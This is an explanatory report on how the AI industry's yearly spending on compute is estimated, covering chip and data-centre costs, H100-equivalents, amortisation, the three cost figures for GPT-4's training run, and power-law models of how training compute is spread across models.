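# How much AI compute the industry buys each year, and how it is estimated

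## What counts as spending on AI compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into developing and running AI models, or the capacity of chips to do that work. Developers use some of it for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers over a vast number of calculations until the model performs well. They use the rest for inference, which is running a trained model to answer users. The final training run is the one that produces a released model. Many experiments come before it, and R&D compute includes both experiments and training but not inference.

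Compute is the largest expense in the AI business. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by a research institute that compiles public data on the industry, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. No official body publishes a world total for compute spending, so researchers infer one from the size of large training runs, company accounts, chip sales and construction budgets. Each measures a different event, so two estimates of the industry's 2025 spending can differ by a factor of two or more without either being wrong.

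### From the chip to the building

An AI chip is a processor that does many arithmetic operations at once. Examples include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia calls GPUs because they descend from graphics chips. Spending on compute means the price the buyer pays, which can be much higher than the cost of making the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

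A chip has to be installed in a server, a machine that also holds ordinary processors, storage and internal wiring. In one breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a server with eight H100s, including networking parts, sold for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Servers are mounted in racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's current standard rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall with 72 Blackwell chips. A cluster is a large number of servers connected by a fast network so that they can share a single job, which adds the cost of switches and cables. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 such systems, the largest now have over 100,000 chips and hardware worth billions of dollars.

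The data centre is the building, or group of buildings, with its power supply and cooling. As of December 2026, Epoch AI puts the full price at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power the computing equipment can draw. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and the facility, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. If the 38% server premium still holds, the chips cost about $19 billion, or half the total. This figure is rough because the premium comes from older H100 machines. An estimate that covers the whole data centre would then be about twice as high as one that covers only the chips at the same site.

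Companies often describe their compute in gigawatts, but those figures can include more than the chips' power. Epoch AI calculates that a server at full load draws 1.53 times the power of its chips. Other IT equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. Total power is 2.44 times chip power, so a facility that draws 244 megawatts at its peak has about 100 megawatts of chips. A "one-gigawatt data centre" can mean a gigawatt of IT power or a gigawatt in total. The second is smaller and cheaper, and typically costs $30 billion.

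### Operations and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a computing job, such as a training run, is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so one H100 running at that speed for a day would do about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

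Since chips differ so much in speed, a plain count of them says little about capacity. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak FLOP/s of the chip ÷ peak FLOP/s of an H100)

Epoch AI gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100 is the unit of comparison because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

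Nvidia's datasheets normally list a chip's speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that most work cannot use. This doubles the listed speed, so Epoch AI halves it before converting. Halving the figure for one chip but not for another makes the comparison between them wrong by a factor of two.

A more serious problem is that all of these are peak speeds. Chips sit idle when data arrive too slowly from memory or other chips, and whole machines stand idle during maintenance. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, which gives some idea of the idle time, though power use does not directly measure useful operations. For inference, the gap between chips can be large. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.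 On that basis, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore a poor unit for estimating how many users the hardware can serve, although it is a good one for measuring how much hardware exists.

Computing capacity also doesn't convert into dollars at a fixed rate, because price-performance, the amount of capacity a dollar of hardware buys, keeps rising. For the chips that companies bought between early 2023 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI finds that it grew 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, and then it roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Compute can therefore more than double in a year while spending grows much more slowly. If spending rises by 70% and price-performance by 45%, capacity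 is multiplied by 1.7 × 1.45, or about 2.5.

### Stocks, additions and yearly costs

The compute stock is all the capacity that exists on a given date, and annual additions are the capacity buyers added during a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock of chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e, triple the total a year earlier. This implies that about 13 million H100e were added in 2025. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the industry is growing so fast that they are close enough for the mistake to go unnoticed.

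Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Money has its own version of this distinction. Capital expenditure is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Amortised cost spreads the purchase price over the asset's useful life, so that each year or project bears a share. Economists often do the spreading with a capital recovery factor, the constant yearly payment that repays one dollar with interest over n years at interest rate r:

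r(1 + r)^n ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

The factor is 0.25 at 8% over five years, so $100 of hardware costs $25 a year. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the facility. Multiplying the $26 billion and $12 billion above by these factors gives $7.8 billion a year. The model's total is $8.5 billion, which leaves about $0.7 billion for electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes if both calculations start from the same capital costs. The same data centre can therefore be counted as a $38 billion purchase or an $8.5 billion yearly cost. The yearly figure is quite uncertain because people disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. It would be about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

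Growth widens the gap between the industry's total capital expenditure and its amortised cost. Suppose capital expenditure rises 70% every year and each purchase is spread evenly over five years, starting with the year of purchase. In a year when expenditure is $100, the amortised cost is only about $45, because it is the average of that year's purchases and the much smaller purchases of the previous four years.

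### One hundred dollars of chips

Most AI chips belong to companies that operate very large data centres. The biggest of these companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. A company's owned fleet is all the chips it owns, including those it rents out. A cloud purchase is compute that a customer rents from the owner of the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute this way.

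Take an invented sale. A chip company sells $100 of chips to a cloud company, which rents them to an AI laboratory.

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips, which the seller records as revenue. With the 38% premium over the price of the chips, the company's servers cost $138. The building and utility works add about $64, based on the proportions in Epoch AI's data centre model, bringing its capital expenditure to roughly $200. To recover that over the life of the equipment and pay for electricity and staff, the company needs about $45 a year. If it charges an AI laboratory $50 a year, the laboratory's accounts show a $50 cloud bill this year and another next year, but no chip purchases.

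Spending on these machines is therefore $100, $200 or $50 a year, depending on whether one looks at the seller, the owner or the user. Each figure is correct, but adding them up would be double counting. The total would be $350 in the first year, when the only new assets cost $200. Double counting can happen at many points in real supply chains. Microsoft gets some compute from smaller AI clouds and rents it to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes, so a sum of cloud revenues can include the same chip twice. Nvidia's cloud division, according to Epoch AI, mostly uses hardware that Nvidia sold and then rents back.

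The opposite error is to miss machines altogether. A survey of cloud bills would miss the compute Google uses to train a model on its own fleet, because Google pays no outside cloud company for it. Likewise, Epoch AI's ownership data assigns rented compute to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear there, although Epoch AI estimates that the two used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

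Chip sales and the rent paid for the same chips may also be recorded in different years. Chip companies record revenue on delivery, often to a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the machines run and a customer pays rent. The seller might record the $100 in 2025, and the laboratory might record its first $50 in 2026. Purchase commitments can cover several years of future spending. If the laboratory signs a five-year contract, the announcement will give the full value of $250, but this year's spending is still $50.

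### Is there a scaling law for spending?

In AI research, a "scaling law" usually relates a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. Here it means a regular pattern in spending, either a stable split of compute between large and small projects or a stable growth rate in the total. Nobody has established either kind of law for the industry.

The record for growth is short and uneven. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Each rate describes its own period well enough, but together they don't establish a constant rate, and Epoch AI says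 its evidence is too thin for stable trendlines in either frontier or total compute. Even if capacity grew at a steady rate, spending might not, because price-performance changes in spurts.

### Counting up and counting down

Without a law to extrapolate from, an estimator has to count, and there are two directions to count in.

One way to estimate spending is to add up the costs of individual projects. The cost of a training run in rented compute is its total FLOP, divided by the speed the chips achieve, times the rental price. For example, if a run of 10^25 FLOP uses H100s at 40% of their 8-bit peak, each chip does about 7.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The run then takes 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $7 million at $2 an hour. At 20% of peak, the cost doubles. The total must also include all other runs, experiments and inference. Developers don't disclose most of these, so totals estimated this way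 tend to be too low.

Another method is to start from chip sales or the buyers' accounts and work down. This misses little hardware, but it includes much that has nothing to do with the well-known AI laboratories. Google and Meta, for example, also use AI chips to choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so even a complete sum of their projects would fall far short of the total from counting chips.

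The two approaches can be checked against each other only where they cover the same machines. Epoch AI made two estimates for OpenAI, one from the power capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents and one from press reports of its cloud bill, and they were broadly similar.

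## GPT-4: three prices for one training run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two figures for the final training run of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. The hardware cost $800 million to buy, and the value it lost during the run, plus electricity, came to $40 million. Renting the same chips from a cloud company would have cost roughly $60 million to $80 million. People quote all three figures as "the cost of GPT-4", so a total across training runs can be wrong by a factor of ten or more if it mixes them.

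### Chip-hours

The rental and amortised methods both start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. If a developer discloses neither number, an estimator can work back from the size of the run:

chip-hours = training compute in FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. For a language model, the training compute is itself usually an estimate:

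training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Developers often keep the number of each secret, so estimators have to guess. Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hour figures accurate only to within a factor of three.

### Renting the chips

The simplest method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price per chip-hour, but that price is hard to choose. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, they found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the public list. They therefore used the list price for a three-year commitment, even for runs of only a few months, because they judged it closest to what a developer would be quoted. They also matched each model to its developer's likely supplier, which for OpenAI was Microsoft.

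Rental estimates were about twice as high, on average, as estimates based on lost hardware value. At that ratio, the rental estimate for GPT-4 would be about $80 million. Part of the difference is real, since rent also covers the building, its staff, idle hours and the cloud company's profit. The rest may be an overestimate, because large developers either own their chips or have private deals.

### Charging for lost value

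The amortised method begins with the price of an installed chip. Cottier and colleagues take the price of the chip alone, multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiply again by 1.23 for the network between servers. They then reduce this price for age:

start value per chip = installed price ÷ exp(years since the chip became available × r × ln 10)

Here r is 0.14, which means that price-performance improves by a factor of 10^0.14, or 38%, each year. A chip therefore loses about 28% of its value a year, simply because newer ones are better. The cost of the run is the value lost while it lasts:

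amortised cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and r × ln 10 is about 0.32. Electricity is a separate item:

energy cost = price per kWh × rated power in kW × average share of rated power × building overhead × chip-hours

The average share for Nvidia chips is 75%. The overhead factor for cooling and power distribution is 1.1 in a hyperscaler's data centre and 1.25 elsewhere.

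The disputed lifetime of AI chips affects the estimates only modestly. They fall by 15% on average if the depreciation rate r is set to 0.10, and rise by 10% if it is set to 0.18. With faster depreciation, a chip loses a larger share of its value each hour, but it is also worth less when training starts, so the two effects partly cancel.

### Buying the cluster

The purchase method leaves out time altogether:

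purchase cost = installed price per chip × number of chips

The formulas can be run in reverse to estimate roughly how many chips the GPT-4 figures represent and how long they ran. The chip was probably Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, and it sold for $15,000 in 2020. With the A100's own server factor of 1.66 and the network factor of 1.23, each chip cost about $30,600 installed, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 of them. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run began in May, about 1.75 years after the first A100s reached buyers, each chip was worth about $17,400 and was losing $0.64 of its value an hour. Electricity averages 9% of the cost across the models in the study. Without that share, the $40 million falls to $36 million, enough for about 57 million chip-hours, or 26,000 chips running for three months. The inputs are rounded and the starting month is a guess, but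 the $800 million and $40 million figures are consistent with each other.

They also show where the twentyfold gap comes from. By May 2022 the chips had lost 43% of their value, and the formula charges none of that loss to GPT-4. Three months of use then took about 8% of the remaining value, which is about 4.5% of the purchase price, or 5% with electricity. Without the discount for age, the same chip-hours on new A100s at the 2020 price would have cost $64 million instead of $36 million.

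A rental bill of $80 million for 57 million chip-hours works out to $1.40 per chip-hour. A customer with a long commitment might have paid closer to $1.05, or $60 million in total.

The purchase figure depends heavily on how much of a cluster's price goes to chips. The factors above imply about half. If the share was 70%, the same 26,000 A100s would have cost about $560 million installed, and some published figures for GPT-4 are closer to $500 million than to $800 million.

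Rental and amortised costs can be added across projects to get a yearly total, but purchase prices can't, because a cluster that trains three models in its lifetime would be counted three times. The developer also may not have paid the full purchase price. According to leaked projections, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, which is about half the $800 million purchase price.

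There is still a case for using the purchase price, the larger number. A laboratory that contracts to rent a chip for most of its useful life has committed to paying nearly the chip's whole cost, even if the training run lasts only three months. The purchase price also shows how much capital someone had to provide before training could start.

### Forty-one models and 142 prices

To see how costs had changed, Cottier and colleagues started from a database of 796 notable models. They kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. They then chose the 41 that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they came out. Their price dataset has 142 entries (90 rental prices and 52 purchase prices) for 24 types of chip.

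The price data is weakest for Google's TPUs, because Google has never sold the generations in the study. The researchers made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of comparable Nvidia chips, then took the geometric mean. For the fourth-generation TPU, the estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, and the mean was $5,176.

The error ranges come from a simulation that varied all the inputs. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% range for purchase cost runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and the range for amortised cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For GPT-4, that gives $400 million to $1.6 billion for the purchase and $12 million to $160 million for the amortised cost, so the two ranges don't overlap. The ranges for models trained on TPUs are wider.

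Only two models had known costs to check the methods against. OPT-175B, a 2022 model from Meta, cost $1.98 million, judging by Meta's training log. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. The final run of BLOOM, an openly released model from a research collaboration, probably cost about $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models, but its estimates were too low both times. Two small runs aren't conclusive, but they are a reason to treat $40 million as a low estimate for GPT-4.

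The growth rate is more certain than the costs themselves. The amortised cost of these top-ten models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices and purchase prices both gave 2.5-fold. The methods probably agree because an error that inflates every cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The choice of models matters more. Without those whose costs depend on the TPU estimates, growth was about threefold a year.

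This is the closest the study comes to a scaling law for spending, but it covers only the largest runs. Even for those, the fit is loose, with time explaining 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Some in the industry expected this sooner. The paper cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that a single training run would probably cost close to a billion dollars that year.

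### Experiments, electricity and staff

AI chips account for an average of 44% of the amortised cost of a final run. The rest of the server takes 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%.

Cottier and colleagues also made estimates for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra that include work outside the final run. They multiplied the final run's compute by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and later adjustments. The evidence for this factor is limited. OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Smaller versions of BLOOM used about 63% of that project's compute. The corresponding figure for GPT-3 is only 14%, but this is a minimum because it leaves out failures and other experiments. Including the extra work raises their estimate of GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to $90 million.

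Research staff then make up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Without shares and options, the staff portion is 19% to 33%. These figures are based on the contributor lists in the models' technical papers and on guesses about how much of their time each person gave. Gemini Ultra's paper lists 941 people, compared with 284 for GPT-4, and its 49% staff portion is probably too high. An estimate of compute spending has to exclude the staff costs but include the experiments.

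### A run of 10^26 operations

The cost of a larger, hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s depends heavily on the inputs. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The run then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour.

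| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 69 million | $139 million |
| Utilisation of 30% | 93 million | $185 million |
| Utilisation of 50% | 56 million | $111 million |
| 8-bit numbers | 35 million | $70 million |
| $1.50 an hour | 69 million | $104 million |
| $3 an hour | 69 million | $208 million |
| 8-bit, 50% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 28 million | $42 million |
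| 16-bit, 30% utilisation, $3 an hour | 93 million | $278 million |

No single change is extreme, but the last two rows differ by a factor of more than six for the same number of operations. The 8-bit row probably overstates the format's advantage, because faster arithmetic doesn't speed up memory or the network, and utilisation may drop.

The other two methods also give very different prices for this run. If an installed H100 costs $40,000 and has been available for a year when training begins, it loses about $1.07 of value an hour, so the run costs $74 million before electricity. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips, which cost $1.3 billion to buy. To finish in 180 days, it needs half as many, and the purchase price falls to about $640 million, while the rental bill stays at $139 million.

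### Kaplan's statement on Claude

These prices assume that the estimated number of operations is right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Under the first set of assumptions in the table, a model below that limit cost less than $139 million to train.

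*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes not only the initial training on text but also reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

An earlier disclosure is consistent with this. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. Amodei's remark about billion-dollar runs had come almost a year before, but he was talking about leading developers in general. Anthropic also said that its future models would be much bigger.

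Kaplan's statement gives only an upper bound, with no figures for individual models, and "most" may leave out the largest. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

Nesov also revised his own estimate for the Opus 4 models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula for training compute. He now guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a quarter as many operations, but his hardware estimate falls only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which run at half the speed of the format he had assumed. An error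 in operations therefore doesn't always produce an equal error in dollars, though it does when the estimator keeps the number format, utilisation and price fixed, as most simple calculations do.

Suppose an estimator credits ten laboratories with one run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each, when each run actually used 10^26. At $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, the estimated total is $5.6 billion instead of $1.4 billion. Multiplying by 2.2 to include experiments raises these totals to $12.2 billion and $3.1 billion. Random errors would partly cancel over ten laboratories, but the errors Kaplan describes mostly go in one direction, so adding more models to the list doesn't remove them.

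Such a bias leaves estimated growth rates accurate only if it stays constant. If public estimates were accurate in 2023 but four times too high in 2026, they would overstate annual growth by a factor of about 1.6, so a true rate of 2.4-fold a year would look like 3.8-fold.

The bias also counteracts the tendency of project-by-project totals to be too low, so an estimate with both faults could be close to the right total by accident.

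Cheaper training runs do not necessarily reduce spending on compute. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That would pay for about 70 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $139 million each, but Anthropic released only a handful of models in those three months.

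## From the largest training runs to all training: the 2025 model-count studies

To estimate the cost of all training from the cost of one run, an estimator has to know how the other runs compare with it. Developers have released thousands of models, many without a public compute estimate, so the estimator has to assume how run sizes are distributed. If the second-largest run is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on, the smaller runs add up to several times the largest. If sizes fall off much faster, the few largest runs make up nearly the whole total.

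Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 depend on this shape. They were meant to count the models that would cross the compute thresholds in AI regulation, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, so they start with the largest run, or with a total, and work down to a number of models. An estimate of spending needs the same relation in reverse.

### From the largest run to the total

Rank a year's N training runs by size, and let C be the compute of the largest. A power law puts the r-th largest run at C ÷ r^s, where the exponent s sets how quickly sizes fall. Adding up the runs gives

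total = C × (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... + 1/N^s)

The sum in brackets is the multiplier that converts the largest run's compute into the total. The largest run's share of that total is one divided by the multiplier.

If s is 2, the runs use C, C/4, C/9, C/16 and so on. Their sum approaches 1.64 (π² ÷ 6) times C but never exceeds it, however many runs there are. If s is 1, the sum has no upper limit. It is roughly ln N + 0.58 times C, so 1,000 runs total about 7.5 times C, and each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds another 2.3 times C.

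| Exponent s | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 18.6 | 61.8 |

When s is well above 1, an estimator can ignore the small runs. At s = 2, the runs below tenth place make up about 6% of the total. At s = 0.5, the 100 largest of 1,000 runs make up only 30%, so the estimate depends mostly on how many small runs the estimator counts. The count has no natural cutoff, because even a student's experiment on a single chip is a training run.

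The number of models above a threshold T gives an easy way to estimate s:

number of runs above T = (C ÷ T)^(1/s)

If T is a tenth of C, about three runs (including the largest) fall within a factor of ten of the largest when s is 2, ten when s is 1, and a hundred when s is 0.5.

### Epoch AI's projection

The more detailed of the two forecasts, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), has six inputs. Three of them determine the size of the largest run: the price of the cluster, the price-performance of its chips and the length of the run. At the start of 2025 the leading clusters cost about $3 billion, enough for about 83,000 H100s at $36,000 per installed chip, the middle of Epoch AI's range. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 100 days, the run comes to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This is not far below Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, released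 in February 2025 and the first model in its data above 10^26.

For later years, Epoch AI assumes that each year investment grows about threefold, price-performance improves 1.3-fold and the length of the training run increases by 13%. Multiplying these rounded rates gives 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute, but the median scenario uses the historical rate of 4.6-fold.

The other three inputs are how many notable models developers publish in a year, how many of those come close to the largest, and how the compute of the rest is distributed. A model is notable if, for example, it set a new state of the art, cost a great deal to train or attracted many citations or users. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time for notable models from 2010 to 2024, then made a histogram of how far each model lay above or below the line. The histogram has a few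 models at the top and a long tail of smaller ones. Epoch AI rescaled it so that the largest run equals 1, then reshaped it until the chosen number of models lay within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it drew a year's worth of models at random from the histogram and counted those above the threshold.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
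| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In an appendix, Epoch AI added up the models' training compute to check whether the world's power supply could support so many of them. The total matters for spending, and in the median scenario it is about five times that of the largest run. A preliminary version required an implausible amount of power in 2030, so Epoch AI reduced the assumed cost of that year's largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

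Epoch AI's scenarios can be translated into a power law, though Epoch AI doesn't assume one. Eleven models within a factor of ten of the largest correspond to an s of about 0.96, and 162 models with that exponent use 6.2 times the training compute of the largest in total, reasonably close to Epoch AI's figure of five. The conservative scenario corresponds to an s of 2.1 and a multiplier of 1.6, and the aggressive scenario to an s of 0.57 and a multiplier of about 25. Each scenario is meant to be plausible, if extreme, so an estimate of total training compute based on the largest run of 2030 could be off by a large factor even if that run's compute were known exactly.

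The number of models near the largest run has grown by 11% a year since 2010, but Epoch AI calls this trend weak and uses the historical median of three models for its conservative scenario. It also found no clear trend in the shape of the distribution. The shape varies from year to year, however, and using the 2017 distribution instead of the 2010 one changes the forecast counts by up to a factor of two.

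Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four thresholds in 2024 and missed by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5 on average, which is respectable for a forecast based only on data from before GPT-3. However, this tested only model counts. A forecast can get the number of models right and their total compute badly wrong, because one very large run counts as a single model but may use half the compute.

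### From a total to the number of models

Epoch AI knew of only one other detailed analysis, published a month earlier. That analysis takes the opposite approach, projecting the total compute available for training and dividing it among models of different sizes in line with past releases, with the largest model's share as a separate assumption. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, both as 90% ranges. It also forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, which corresponds to an s of about 0.85.

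A larger share for the largest model raises C but lowers the multiplier, and these changes have opposite effects on the number of runs above a given size. Suppose all of a year's training comes to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest run takes 20% of it, C is 5 × 10^26 and the multiplier is 5, which fits an s of 1 and about 83 runs. Five runs are then above 10^26 and 50 are above 10^25. If the largest run takes 40%, C doubles to 10^27 but the multiplier falls to 2.5, which needs an s of about 1.5. About five runs are still above 10^26, but the number above 10^25 falls to 22 because less compute is left for the other runs.

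This is a problem for anyone running the calculation backwards, from a model count to the size of the largest run. Five models above 10^26 FLOP are equally compatible with a largest run of 5 × 10^26 and one of 10^27. Counts at two thresholds are more informative. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. That fifteenfold difference in counts, across a tenfold difference in compute, again gives an s of about 0.85. But with only two models above the upper threshold, a third would have lowered the ratio to ten and raised s to 1.

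### Twenty-five models in order of size

A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 allows a more direct test. It names 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and gives a figure for 25 of them, from 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 down to 10^25 for two models by the start-up Inflection. These 25 total 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.7 times the figure for Grok-3.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of size against the logarithm of rank gives an s of 1.05, or 0.8 without Grok-3. Over 1,000 runs, those exponents give multipliers of 6.4 and 15.5. Removing one model out of 25 therefore more than doubles the multiplier. The total changes less, because the multiplier then applies to the next-largest run, which is only a third of Grok-3's size.

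The line also fits the top of the list poorly. The second-largest run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26, is smaller than an s of 1 would predict, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in third place is less than half the predicted size. The list then flattens out, with nine models between 3 and 6 × 10^25. There are too few points, over too narrow a range, to distinguish a power law from other long-tailed curves.

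Pooling the models also mixes the spread of sizes within a year with the growth of all runs over time. Sorting the models by year of announcement separates the two.

| Announced in | Models with a figure | Largest (FLOP) | Sum (FLOP) | Sum ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 8.4 |
| First half of 2025 | 7 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 8.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 |

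In 2024 many developers reached roughly the scale of GPT-4 and nobody went far beyond it, so the largest run was a small part of the total. In early 2025 Grok-3 alone made up more than half. Applying the 2024 multiplier to Grok-3 would have predicted 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, almost five times the total for the listed models of early 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 row covers only half a year and all three rows leave out runs below 10^25 FLOP. But it would take an enormous number of small runs to close a gap that large.

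In every year a few runs are far larger than the rest, a pattern Epoch AI finds as far back as 2010, but the exponent varies too much to use as a constant. A multiplier of about five is a sensible middle value for notable models, and recent precedents range from two to eight.

### Runs that nobody lists

All of these calculations use public databases, which have large gaps. Epoch AI's main database includes training compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. How much a gap matters depends heavily on where in the ranking it occurs.

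Small models are the most numerous omissions and probably the least serious. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were both notable and had a compute estimate. The other 240 were outside the data behind its projection. Even if each had used 10^24 FLOP, together they would add only 2.4 × 10^26, about half of Grok-3's training compute. That total is probably too high, because Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that 86% of the downloadable models above 10^23 FLOP had used less than 10^24.

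The definition of a notable model also affects how many small runs are counted. Epoch AI now requires more than 5,000 citations for a model to qualify on citations alone. To qualify on cost, a model must have cost over $1 million and at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far. This minimum rises with the record cost, so a small model that would have qualified in 2020 may not qualify today. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers to include the one that used the most compute, so the smaller ones often go uncounted. With an s near 1, these rules change the multiplier even when developers train the same models.

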